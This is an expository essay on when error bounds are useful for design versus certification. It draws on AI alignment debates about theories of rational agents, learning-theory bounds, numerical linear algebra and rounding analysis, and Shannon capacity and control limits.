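# When is an error bound useful? Guidance for design and numerical certification in theories of rational agents

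## What an error bound says and what it can be used for

An error bound is a theorem that limits how wrong a method, model or theory can be, given stated assumptions. Numerical analysts prove such bounds for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and learning theorists prove them for the mistakes a trained classifier will make on cases outside its training data. Some bounds are close to the true error, but many are far above it, and occasionally a bound is too large to rule anything out. For example, a proof that a classifier errs at most 125% of the time is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

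Mathematicians keep proving weak bounds of this kind because a bound's formula can be useful even when its numerical value is not. The formula can show how the error shrinks as data or computing time grows, and which features of the problem make the error large. This is often enough to choose between two algorithms, but not to decide whether a system should run a power grid, which requires a number that meets a threshold. Design guidance means using a bound's form to choose or improve a method, while certification means using its numerical value to show that a particular system meets a required threshold.

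### The dispute over tightness

The difference matters in an argument among AI safety researchers about mathematical theories of rational agents. Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. He meant a mindset that treats intelligence as more like momentum, which physics defines exactly, than like reproductive fitness, which nobody can write down for a real animal. The phrase set off a long discussion, much of it about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was right to seek a theory of agency as a way to make AI safe.

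In a 2020 discussion with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah doubted that an imprecise theory of rationality could support anything several steps removed from it. Filan replied that an inexact theory might still support further theory if it was mathematical and came with "error bars", because the next theory up could then allow for failures in the one beneath. For instance, a computer works even though some of its transistors fail, because the layers above the logic gates allow for a certain amount of failure.

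Shah agreed that error bars would help but doubted that they would be narrow enough. Shah wrote that it would be surprising if mathematical theories of embedded rationality came with tight error bounds, where "tight" meant "not so wide as to be useless". As evidence, Shah cited deep learning, where theories of why neural networks perform well on new data gave no such bounds, to Shah's knowledge, except in special cases that did not cover the field's main successes.

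Shah uses "tight" to mean useful. In mathematics, the word more often describes a bound close to the true error, and a loose bound is one far above it. A bound can be tight in this sense without being useful, or useful without being tight. If a system fails 30% of the time and a theorem shows that it fails at most 31% of the time, the bound is tight but doesn't help a buyer who can tolerate only 1%. If the true failure rate is one in a trillion and the theorem gives an upper bound of one in a million, the bound is loose by a factor of a million but more than good enough for most purposes.

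Shah's reply also changed Filan's "error bars" to "error bounds". Bousquet's summer school slides, *Remarks on Statistical Learning Theory* (2003), distinguish the two. An error bar is an estimate of variance. A Bayesian error bar holds for most repetitions of a procedure that draws a new problem from a prior distribution each time, and only if that prior is correct. An error bound holds for most samples from one fixed problem. A designer who wants to build a second theory on a first is concerned with one particular problem, so Shah's change of wording was fair to Filan's argument.

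These theories concern embedded agents, which most existing theories of rationality do not cover. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, receives observations and sends out actions through fixed channels and is otherwise separate from its world. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call such agents "dualistic". They have to be larger than their environment, and they tend not to reason about themselves. An embedded agent, such as a person or a computer, is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. It cannot hold a complete model of its surroundings, which include the agent itself. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, quoted in Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022), described the research as an attempt to remove simplifying assumptions, such as the assumption that an agent knows every logical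 consequence of its beliefs. Proofs of error bounds rely on assumptions of this kind, so Shah's doubt had some force even without the example of deep learning.

### Kosoy's three plans

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), ranked the goals of theoretical safety research by the strength of the guarantee each would give. The ranking appeared in a comment on *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), a summary of the MIRI debate posted that June. HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", the name of MIRI's programme.

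Plan A is to produce a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm meets the definition. Instead of a proof, Kosoy would accept theoretical and empirical evidence as solid as that in cryptography, where security proofs commonly rely on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve.

Plan B keeps the definition and the practical algorithm, but researchers prove that a different, impractical algorithm is aligned. They then argue informally and from experiments that the practical one is just as good. Kosoy's analogy was Q-learning, in which an agent learns a value for each action in each situation. The basic version provably converges to the right values. Deep Q-learning is based on the basic version but estimates the values with a neural network, and it had no known guarantee of this kind when Kosoy wrote.

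Plan C requires enough theory to rigorously model every way an algorithm could fail, but relies on informal and empirical arguments, rather than a proof, that a given algorithm avoids all of them. Kosoy's precedent was the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Kosoy argued that it made reasoning about overfitting more exact, even though people don't know how to compute it in practical cases.

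Kosoy thought that a sane civilization would build no artificial general intelligence before Plan A was ready, and that our actual civilization should use the best plan available by the time competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. Shah was more optimistic about all three plans than about MIRI's work because the plans concern the system that people will eventually build, while MIRI's work seemed to contribute only indirectly.

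Error bounds serve a different purpose in each plan. Plan A requires certification, or evidence that can substitute for it. Plan C requires design guidance, which could come from bounds that nobody can evaluate. In Plan B, a theorem certifies an algorithm that nobody will run and guides the design of a copy that people will run, so the plan depends on how much of the guarantee still holds for the copy.

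### One bound taken apart

A standard result of learning theory shows where the numbers come from. Suppose a learner sees n labelled examples and then picks one classifier h from a finite class H. The members of H are hypotheses, and |H| is how many there are. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √[ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

The left side of the bound is the error rate on new cases, and the training error is the error rate on the n examples. The difference between them is the generalization gap, and the square-root term is an upper limit on that gap.

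The proof starts with a single classifier fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its training error understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But the learner searched H for a classifier that did well on these same examples, and a large enough class will contain some that did well by luck. The proof therefore adds up the Hoeffding bound over every classifier in H. Setting the total, |H|e^(−2nε²), equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the error bound.

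The sample size n is in the formula's denominator, under a square root, so halving the limit takes four times the data. How a bound shrinks or grows with some quantity, ignoring constant factors, is called its rate. The complexity term ln|H| raises the limit when there are more candidates to choose from, but because it is a logarithm, doubling the class adds only 0.69 to it. The confidence term ln(1/δ) accounts for the chance that the sample was misleading. With 10,000 examples and 2^1000 hypotheses, cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the limit only from 0.187 to 0.188.

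The proof assumes, though the formula does not show it, that the examples come independently from a single source and that future cases will come from the same one. In *The State of Tight Bounds*, a web page on the subject, the machine-learning researcher John Langford calls this a significant limitation because people often cannot believe the assumption holds for natural learning problems. A practitioner who commented there gave the example of a prostate cancer detector whose makers validate it only on men in the United States and then release it worldwide. Data sets with several samples from each patient also break the assumption. In both cases the formula still yields a number, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is a valid bound.

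With δ at 0.05, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| Candidates the learner could choose from | Limit on the gap with 10,000 examples | Examples needed to bring the limit to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, fixed beforehand | 0.012 | about 600 |
| 2^1000 | 0.19 | about 139,000 |
| 2^60,000 | 1.44 | about 8.3 million |

Singling out one member of a class of 2^1000 takes 1,000 bits, about the storage of 31 ordinary 32-bit numbers. The larger class corresponds to 1,875 such numbers, which would make a tiny neural network by the standards of deep learning. For that class the limit is 1.44. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it adds no information. At this sample size the limit passes 1 once the class has more than about 2^28,850 members. Bousquet used a stricter standard, that a classification error should lie between 0 and 1/2, presumably because a coin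 toss already achieves 1/2. The limit passes 1/2 at about 2^7,200 members. Bousquet told the students that most theoretical bounds are useless as numbers because their values are far greater than 1.

A vacuous bound can still be valid, meaning that when its assumptions hold, the true error exceeds it with probability at most δ. The small network might err on 2% of new cases, and the theorem would still be correct. The bound is loose because the proof covers every possible source of data, including malicious ones, and allows for every candidate in the class, including absurd rules that no sensible training method would select. The proof also adds up the candidates' probabilities of an unrepresentative sample as if these events never overlapped, though a sample that is unrepresentative for one classifier is usually unrepresentative for a nearly identical one.

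The table's top row describes a different procedure from the other two. An engineer trains a network by any method and then tests it on 10,000 fresh examples. Because the network is fixed before the test, it counts as a single classifier, and the complexity term is ln 1, which is 0. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most 0.012 above the measured one. This is an a posteriori bound, which uses the method's actual output or fresh test data. An a priori bound comes from general properties of the problem before the method runs. The limits of 0.19 and 1.44 are a priori because they can be calculated from n, |H| and δ alone.

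Bounds on agents often replace the error rate with regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best policy in some comparison class.

The probability in a probabilistic bound of either sort describes how the procedure performs over many draws of data. Suppose the theorem holds for 95% of samples, and this sample has produced a training error of 2%. We can't conclude that the true error has a 95% chance of lying within the stated gap of that 2%, because the samples for which the theorem fails may be the ones that produce training errors this low. The statistician Radford Neal made this point in a tutorial, and Langford fully agreed. Giving a probability for this particular sample requires further assumptions about which errors were likely to begin with. Langford still thought the weaker statement was useful. A manager who has given an employee a learning problem needs some way to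 check the employee's claim of success, and a method that is seldom wrong is worth having even if it assigns no probability to this one claim.

### Two standards for a useful bound

Bousquet told the summer school that whether a bound is good depends on its intended use. In his slides he distinguished three levels of use and gave a blunt verdict on each, warning that these were personal opinions.

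Using an error bound quantitatively means treating its value as an estimate of the error. Bousquet called this hopeless because the error behaves in complicated ways, the usual proof techniques are sharp only in the limit of large samples, and more precise techniques produce formulas too messy to read. Bousquet recommended cross-validation instead, which trains on part of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats the process with a different part held out each time.

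Model selection requires less of a bound. A designer computes the bound for several candidate models and picks the model with the smallest value, so the bound can be ten times too high for every model as long as it is smallest for the best one. Bousquet saw little hope for this use either, and again preferred cross-validation where possible. But he called qualitative use, in which the designer builds an algorithm around the quantities that appear in the bound, "very reasonable". The resulting algorithm will not have the best parameter settings, but it should have some robustness. For this purpose, Bousquet advised ignoring the bound's value and finding out what causes the deviations and how.

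Langford considered bounds by purpose instead of by level. Bounds can help people judge whether a learned predictor works well enough for the problem to count as solved, and understand what learning essentially involves. They can also suggest algorithms or directly imply them, since people can use any bound that depends on the training data to choose the predictor that minimizes it. Langford was more hopeful than Bousquet about this last approach and listed several algorithms for which it "almost" worked, including support vector machines and decision trees.

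Langford's page also matches kinds of bound to these purposes. Bounds from held-out test data are the best available for judging a predictor but give little help with understanding or design, while bounds from the training data show how many examples different representations need but are not very effective for judging. In learning theory, bounds routinely pass one standard and fail the other. The fresh-data limit of 0.012 would satisfy many buyers, but it would be the same for a neural network, a decision tree or a table of guesses, so it doesn't help a designer choose which to build. The limit of 1.44 would satisfy no buyer, but a designer can learn from its formula that a class that takes sixty times as many bits to describe needs about sixty times as many examples for the same gap. One reader of Langford's page objected that the demand for tightness would have eliminated many loose bounds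 that had given useful guidance, and asked what separates those from worthless ones.

Not every theorem about agents offers guidance. Tiling theorems, from Demski's own field, concern when an agent would trust a successor or another agent with its goals. Demski concedes in *Understanding Trust* that they "have a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice.

Whether an error bound must give useful numbers depends on what a theory of embedded agents is for. In the Filan–Shah exchange, Filan wanted to build further theory that tolerates failures in the theory below it, which requires knowing roughly how many failures to expect. A vacuous bound doesn't provide that estimate, so Shah was right to demand useful numbers. Kosoy's Plan C does not need them, because it requires only the qualitative use of bounds that Bousquet endorsed.

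Deep learning, which Shah cites as evidence, only partly supports the objection. A priori error bounds for large networks may be vacuous, but a test on 10,000 fresh examples will estimate a network's error rate accurately whatever its size. The test can't cover conditions that nobody can sample, such as the behaviour of an agent more capable than any yet built, in a world that its own actions have changed. A usable number for those conditions would have to come from theory.

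## How a loose bound guided the design of numerical software

Numerical analysts use a priori error bounds to design an algorithm and a posteriori bounds to check its answers. James Wilkinson, who programmed some of the first electronic computers at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, drew this distinction in *A survey of error analysis of matrix algorithms* (1968). He wrote that an a priori analysis mainly exposes an algorithm's basic weaknesses and shows roughly where its limits lie, and that a posteriori bounds are "of much more value" in practice.

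The errors come from rounding, because a computer keeps a fixed number of digits and so rounds the result of almost every operation. The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error that one rounding normally causes. It is about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision (64 bits per number), 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision (32 bits) and 0.0005 in half precision (16 bits). One such error is harmless, but a large calculation contains billions of them.

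### Backward error

Hammarling and Higham describe how Wilkinson came to his method of analysis. During the Second World War, he solved twelve equations in twelve unknowns on a ten-digit desk calculator. Near the end of the calculation, a coefficient appeared with four leading zeros, so he expected at most six correct digits in the solution. He was puzzled when he substituted the solution into the original equations and the two sides agreed to all ten digits.

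Both observations can be true, because an inaccurate solution to one set of equations can be the exact solution to a very similar set. The backward error of a computed answer is the smallest change to the problem's data that would make the answer exact. The forward error is the distance from the computed answer to the true one. As a rule of thumb, the forward error is at most about the backward error times the condition number, which measures how strongly the true answer responds to small changes in the data (Higham 2020, *What Is Backward Error?*).

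The rule separates error caused by the algorithm from error caused by the problem's sensitivity. A large condition number will make the answer inaccurate whatever the method, so a designer should focus on keeping the backward error small. The rule also gives a natural standard for "small". If the data come from measurements with three reliable digits, a backward error in the tenth digit doesn't matter.

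### Why elimination needs pivoting

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, subtracts multiples of one equation from the others until only one unknown remains. Consider this pair:

0.0001x + y = 1
x + y = 2

The solution is close to x = 1.0001, y = 0.9999. To remove x from the second equation, we subtract 10,000 times the first, which leaves −9,999y = −9,998. A machine that keeps three digits rounds both numbers to −10,000 and computes y = 1. The first equation then gives x = 0 instead of about 1.

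The problem's condition number is only about 4, too small to explain the error. But the computed answer exactly solves a system whose second equation is x + 2y = 2, so the backward error is as large as the coefficients. Error analysis shows that this happens because rounding errors are proportional to the numbers being rounded, and elimination turned a coefficient of 1 into −9,999. The bound on the backward error is proportional to the growth factor, which is the largest number that appears during elimination divided by the largest coefficient at the start.

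The growth came from the multiplier of 10,000, the result of dividing by the small coefficient 0.0001. If we swap the two equations first, the multiplier is 0.0001, and the same three-digit machine finds x = 1 and y = 1, correct to three digits. Partial pivoting applies this remedy at every step. Among the remaining equations, the program picks the one with the largest coefficient for the unknown it is about to remove, so no multiplier exceeds 1.

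With pivoting, each step changes a coefficient by at most the size of the largest current coefficient, so the largest can double at each step and the growth factor can reach 2ⁿ⁻¹ after n − 1 steps. For 100 equations, this is about 6 × 10²⁹. Multiplying by u in double precision gives a bound on the backward error of 7 × 10¹³ times the size of the data. The bound is already vacuous at 54 equations, although people routinely solve systems of many thousands. According to Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the guide to the LAPACK library of linear algebra routines, growth on this scale typically occurs only on matrices constructed specially for numerical analysis courses.

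The analysis was thus useful for design, although its numerical bound was far too loose to be useful. In a 1961 paper, Wilkinson reported a reasonable bound on growth for general matrices only when the method chose pivots by size at every stage. He called the bound "far from sharp" but valued its proof, which showed what limits the growth. He was harsher about the numbers in the 1968 survey, where he called it "a remarkable fact" that nobody had found useful a priori bounds for any elimination-type algorithm on general matrices.

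Error analysis also led designers towards algorithms built from rotations and reflections. These operations don't stretch the matrix or make the problem more sensitive, and Wilkinson showed that their rounding errors at most add up. He said such considerations had led to the more successful eigenvalue algorithms of his day. His laboratory's newest computer solved almost all its eigenvalue problems with algorithms unknown in 1950.

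### How the software checks an answer

LAPACK's error bounds contain a factor for how rounding errors grow with the dimension n. According to the LAPACK guide on Netlib, the true error usually grows in proportion to n, but analysts can generally prove only a bound of order n³ because they cannot rule out the extremely unlikely case in which all the rounding errors reinforce one another. The guide therefore suggests setting the factor to 10n, which "will often give a reasonable bound".

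For 1,000 equations in single precision, n³u is about 60 and 10nu is about 0.0006, before multiplying by the condition number. The bound of 60 is proven but vacuous, while 0.0006 is credible but unproven. Higham (2002), in *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, attaches little importance to the constants in such bounds, which usually make them too large by orders of magnitude. He considers it most important that a bound exists. If it isn't small for every input, he thinks it should show which features of the algorithm cause the trouble. He recommends computing sharp bounds a posteriori.

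For linear equations this takes little work. Write the system as Ax = b, where A holds the coefficients, and substitute the computed solution x̂. The residual r = Ax̂ − b measures how badly x̂ fails to satisfy the equations. If κ is the condition number, then, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *A priori and a posteriori bounds in matrix computations* derives,

relative error in x̂ ≤ κ × (size of r) / (size of b)

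In the small example above, κ is about 4 and b has size 2, measured by its largest entry. The wrong answer, x = 0 and y = 1, leaves a residual of 1. Its error bound is 200%, so it fails the check. The answer from the pivoted calculation, x = 1 and y = 1, leaves a residual of 0.0001. Its error bound is 0.02%, about twice the true error of 0.01%. Computing this bound requires no assumption about how the rounding errors accumulated.

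Checking a computed answer requires a trustworthy condition number κ and an accurate residual. A tiny residual doesn't guarantee a small error when κ is huge, and Wilkinson warned that a program should compute residuals with extra precision, because otherwise the error in the residual may exceed the residual. With these precautions, engineers can adopt a method with a terrible worst case, because the software can check each answer. LAPACK's "expert" routines for linear systems return error bounds that account for growth, so a user who met the 2ⁿ⁻¹ case would find out. Testing a trained classifier on fresh data serves a similar purpose.

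A program can also compute its own error bound as it runs. In a 1986 passage that Higham quotes, Wilkinson recalled doing this on the laboratory's ACE computer. He modified an existing program to add the absolute value of each result to a running total. Multiplying such a total by u gives an error bound based on the numbers that occurred in the computation.

Engineers who simulate stresses or heat flow by splitting an object into a mesh of small elements use the same division of labour. *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations* (2021) describes a priori bounds for these methods as a source of rough information about convergence and stability. Such a bound depends on the unknown exact solution, so it can't be computed for a given mesh. Where it can be estimated, it is usually much larger than the true error.

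### The dot product in half precision

Low-precision arithmetic has made the weakness of worst-case bounds harder to ignore. The simplest example is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of n numbers pair by pair and adds the products. Matrix multiplication consists of dot products, and many other error analyses build on the analysis of the dot product.

Working from left to right, the computer rounds the first product once when it forms it and again at each of the n − 1 additions. Each rounding multiplies the value by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. If nu is less than 1, the combined effect of n such factors differs from 1 by at most

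γ = nu / (1 − nu)

The error in the dot product is then at most γ times Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, the sum of the sizes of the individual products.

In half precision u is 2⁻¹¹, or 1/2,048. With 1,000 terms γ is 0.95, so the theorem doesn't guarantee even one correct digit. With 2,048 terms nu equals 1, so the denominator is zero and there is no bound. Yet *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) reports errors only on the order of 0.01 for half-precision dot products of about this length, computed from random numbers between 0 and 1.

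The worst case requires every rounding error to have the maximum size and the same sign. Analysts had long used a rule of thumb that errors of mixed sign partly cancel, so √n can replace n in the bound. Higham and Mary turned this rule into a theorem by assuming that rounding errors behave like independent random variables with mean zero. Taking logarithms turns the product of n rounding factors into a sum, and Hoeffding's inequality, which also produced the learning bound for a finite class, limits how far the sum is likely to be from its mean. The new constant is approximately λ√n·u, and a larger λ gives a higher probability that the bound holds.

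For 2,048 terms in half precision, the bound with λ = 1 is √n·u, or about 0.022, but the theorem guarantees nothing at that value of λ. To guarantee the bound with 95% probability, λ must be about 4.8, which raises the bound to 0.11. This value is conservative because the proof adds up the chances of failure for all 2,048 products. In 5,000 single-precision trials with numbers between 0 and 1, the bound with λ = 1 failed only once, and λ = 1.02 would have covered that case.

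The added assumption is false, strictly speaking, because a computer rounds the same number the same way every time. Usually this does no harm, but Higham and Mary found two cases in which it does:

- When a program adds 100 million non-negative products in single precision, the running total eventually becomes so large that many additions leave it unchanged. The errors then lean in one direction, and after about a million terms the total error outgrows the bound. In half precision this starts at about 10,000 terms. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) also reports that a probabilistic bound stopped holding for long non-negative vectors.
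- When all the products are equal, the program repeats the same rounding error until the total passes the next power of two. Repeated errors reinforce each other, and no fixed λ repairs the bound, because the error grows at a faster rate.

Programmers can use this kind of analysis to check individual outputs. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) studied tests of GPU kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on graphics processors. Developers usually accept a kernel's output if it lies within a hand-picked tolerance of a reference answer, and one test in the Liger-Kernel library allowed an absolute difference of 10,000. Shi's tool, numoracle, instead calculates a limit for each output number from the actual inputs and the places where the kernel rounds. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. On one GPU, it caught 116 of 124 deliberately faulty kernels,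 while four sets of fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83.

Shi specifies that the tool's probability refers to a model of random rounding errors, since rerunning the same kernel on the same input would repeat the same errors. The model is unsuitable for structured inputs such as arrays of identical values. For such inputs, a tester can switch to a mode that drops the zero-mean assumption and uses worst-case bounds, though those bounds still depend on assumptions about the hardware and the kernel.

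### A rate, a dependency and an assumption

A designer can learn from the dot-product formula even at 2,048 terms, where it gives no bound. The bound grows with the number of times the computer rounds each product, and adding the products in a different order can reduce that number. Storing the running total in a more precise format instead makes each rounding error smaller. Applying Higham's analysis to these options gives the following worst-case bounds, as fractions of Σ|xᵢyᵢ|.

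| How the program adds 2,048 half-precision products | Most roundings for any product | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| From left to right | 2,048 | none |
| In 32 blocks of 64, then adding the block totals | 95 | 0.049 |
| In pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on | 12 | 0.006 |
| From left to right in single precision, rounding to half precision at the end | 2,048 in single, 1 in half | 0.0006 |

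The error bound for a dot product depends on Σ|xᵢyᵢ|. When large positive and negative products cancel, this sum is far greater than the dot product, and the relative error can be large even with few terms. A more detailed bound for sums is u times the total size of all the intermediate results, so Higham's design rule is to keep those results small. Finding the order of summation that minimizes this bound is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method, but a programmer can follow the rule without finding the best order.

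Even the worst-case bound is guaranteed only if no number becomes too small for the format to represent properly. When Higham and Mary factorized 1,164 matrices from real applications, 25 violated this bound because of such underflow. Of the remaining 1,139, all but two satisfied the much smaller √n bound with λ = 1.

Engineers can sometimes change the arithmetic to make an assumption true. Stochastic rounding chooses randomly between the two nearest representable numbers, with the closer one proportionally more likely. Connolly, Higham and Mary, in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, proved that each rounding error then has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were. This is weaker than independence but enough for a √n bound. Such bounds hold unconditionally with stochastic rounding, as *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) points out, but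 remain a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding.

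## Limits from information theory as targets for design

Each of Wilkinson's bounds limits the error of one algorithm, so we can't use it to tell whether another algorithm would do better. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data, includes proven limits on how well any possible method can perform. The gap between such a limit and the performance of the best existing method is the most that further work can gain.

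### Channel capacity and its converse

A channel carries symbols from a sender to a receiver and adds noise. In a binary symmetric channel, each bit has the same probability p of arriving flipped, independently of the others. To protect a message, the sender uses a code, which turns k message bits into a longer block of n bits, called a codeword. The code's rate is k/n.

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every such channel has a capacity, C. At any rate below C, there are codes with long enough blocks to make the probability of a decoding error as small as the sender likes. No code can do this at rates above C, by the converse theorem.

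A counting argument shows where the capacity comes from. Suppose that p is 0.11 and n is 1,000. The noise will flip about 110 bits, and there are roughly 2^500 likely patterns of flips, so each codeword can arrive as any of about 2^500 blocks. Only 2^1000 blocks of this length exist. The receiver can tell codewords apart only if their sets of likely blocks hardly overlap, which leaves room for about 2^500 codewords, or 500 message bits. The capacity is therefore 0.5. For any p,

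C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

To prove that codes near this rate exist, Shannon chose codewords at random and showed that below capacity the overlaps seldom cause errors.

Above capacity, a crude calculation can rule out reliable communication. At a rate of 0.6, a 1,000-bit block carries 600 message bits, but the receiver can learn only about 500 bits from it. Fano's inequality then gives an error probability of at least 0.165, whatever the code and however powerful the receiver's computer. This bound is loose, since even the best code would fail more than 99% of the time, but it is enough for a designer who needs at most one failure in a thousand to reject this rate.

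Shannon's proof did not provide a practical code. With 500 message bits, a receiver that checked every codeword of a random code would have to make 2^500 comparisons.

### Half a century of closing the gap

According to *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006), the field's central objective for the next fifty years was to find practical codes that approached capacity. Much of the work concerned a channel with Gaussian noise, a standard model of a radio link. The capacity of this channel is W log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second, where W is the bandwidth and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power.

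Engineers measure the remaining gap in decibels (dB) of signal power, where 3 dB is about a factor of two and 10 dB is a factor of ten. Without coding, limiting errors to one per 100,000 bits requires a signal energy per bit 9.6 dB above the noise level. With unlimited bandwidth, Shannon's limit is −1.59 dB. Engineers therefore knew that coding could save at most 11.2 dB, a factor of about 13 in power, before they had codes that saved most of it.

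Early codes gained little, only 0.9 dB for a 31-bit Hamming code and 2.3 dB for the 23-bit Golay code. Costello and Forney trace part of the shortfall to receivers that rounded each incoming signal to 0 or 1 before decoding, which generally loses 2 to 3 dB. The codes were also very short.

Coding theorists of the time mostly tried to maximize the minimum distance, the number of positions in which the two most similar codewords differ. A large minimum distance guarantees that the receiver can correct a certain number of errors in any positions. But the codes that finally came close to capacity did not have a large minimum distance. Turbo codes, which Claude Berrou and colleagues introduced in 1993, encode the data twice, the second time in an order scrambled by an interleaver. Two decoders then take turns improving their estimates of each bit, each passing on only information the other doesn't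 already have. At one error per 100,000 bits, a turbo code with a 65,536-bit interleaver came within about 0.7 dB of the Shannon limit. NASA's standard code, which was about as complex to decode, had a coding gain about 1.6 dB smaller.

Low-density parity-check codes closed most of the remaining gap. Robert Gallager had invented them decades earlier, but they were too complex for the computers of the time. Each check involves only a few bits, and the decoder passes probabilities back and forth between bits and checks. Researchers later learned to calculate the noise level at which a very long code of a given design would start to fail, so they could adjust the design to raise that threshold. One design had a calculated threshold within 0.0045 dB of the Shannon limit. Another came within 0.040 dB in simulations with blocks of ten million bits, at about one error per million bits.

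A gap of 0.040 dB is less than 1% in power, so a better code can save almost no more power for long blocks at that rate and error level. Costello and Forney describe researchers turning to shorter blocks of about 1,000 bits. Capacity was less informative about other requirements. Turbo codes' small minimum distance causes an error floor, where extra power hardly reduces the error rate. This matters to a user who needs an error rate far below one in 100,000.

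### What capacity omits at finite length

Capacity describes what is possible as blocks become infinitely long. A short command to a machine can't wait for ten million bits to accumulate. For a block of n bits and a permitted error probability ε, the highest possible rate is approximately

R ≈ C − √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε)

*Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025) credits this normal approximation to Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú, who built on earlier work by Strassen. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal random variable exceeds with probability ε. V, the dispersion, measures how much the information reaching the receiver varies. For a binary symmetric channel, V = p(1 − p)[log₂((1 − p)/p)]².

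With p = 0.11, V is 0.891. For a block length of n = 1,000 and an error probability of ε = 0.001, √(V/n) is 0.0298 and Q⁻¹(ε) is 3.09, so the rate penalty is 0.092. The best achievable rate is therefore about 0.41, and a block carries about 408 message bits instead of the 500 it would carry at capacity.

The missing 92 bits are a margin for blocks with more flips than average. The average block has 110 flips, with a standard deviation of 9.9. To fail only once in a thousand blocks, a code must handle about 141 flips, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the average. Each extra flip reduces the receiver's information by log₂(0.89/0.11), or 3.02 bits, so about 31 extra flips account for the 92 bits.

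| Block length | Penalty | Approximate best rate | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.292 | 0.21 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.029 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.497 | 99.4% |

The row for 100 bits is rough because the formula omits a remainder of order (log n)/n, which *Performance Analysis of Multiple-Antenna Ambient Backscatter Systems at Finite Blocklengths* (2022) writes out. The value of (log₂ n)/n is about 0.07 at 100 bits, compared with 0.01 at 1,000.

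Suppose an engineer has a 1,000-bit code with a rate of 0.40 that meets the error target. Capacity is 25% above that rate, but the normal approximation, which accounts for the code's finite length, shows room for only 2 or 3% more data. That gain may not justify another year of work. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) therefore advises designers to aim for the error rate that the normal approximation predicts, and reports that some well-known codes already come very close to it at short lengths.

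Maximizing capacity can also lead to the wrong design. *Goodput Maximization with Quantized Feedback in the Finite Blocklength Regime* (2022) examined systems in which the receiver reports the channel's condition to the sender in a few bits. The reporting scheme that is best for infinitely long blocks may not be best for finite ones. *Quantized Polar Code Decoders* (2019) used the finite-length formula to choose the threshold at which a decoder rounds its input, because maximizing capacity had given a poor threshold. It concluded that finite-length effects probably did not explain the whole problem.

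The normal approximation is an estimate, so it can serve as a design target but can't prove that a particular rate is impossible. Such a proof requires one of the finite-length converse bounds that it approximates.

### How much a controller gains from observation

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a comparable limit for controllers, which act on a system instead of sending messages. The limit uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A system equally likely to be in any of 2^k states has k bits of entropy, and a controller that forces it into one known state removes all k bits.

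An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, while a closed-loop controller observes first. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the entropy that the closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop action can remove. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is the number of bits of information the controller has about the system.

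In the proof, observation first reduces the controller's average uncertainty about the system by I(X;C). The action it takes after each possible reading can then remove at most ΔH_open more. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state as the controller, so the total reduction can't exceed I(X;C) + ΔH_open.

Their simplest example is a switch that is either 0 or 1, with a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. If both positions are equally likely, the switch has one bit of entropy, and flipping it blindly removes none. A controller that sees the position can always set the switch to 0, removing the whole bit. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it supplies half a bit, by the same calculation as for the noisy channel. The switch then ends at 0 with probability 0.89, so half a bit of entropy remains. With either sensor, the controller removes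 exactly as much entropy as the limit allows.

The limit can also show that a sensor is inadequate. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow at every step. If even the mildest available action doubles the range of possible positions, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the range from growing. No control algorithm can compensate for a sensor that supplies less. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies this approach to reducing drag in turbulent flow, and notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to more general costs. The extension is useful because a controller can achieve low entropy and still fail, as a heating system does if it holds a room at a constant but uncomfortable 40°C.

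The limit is attractive in agent foundations, the study of mathematical theories of agents, because a researcher could also use it to infer something about an agent's knowledge from its effects, without knowing how the agent works. If a controller removes 20 more bits of entropy than any blind action could, it must have learned at least 20 bits about its surroundings.

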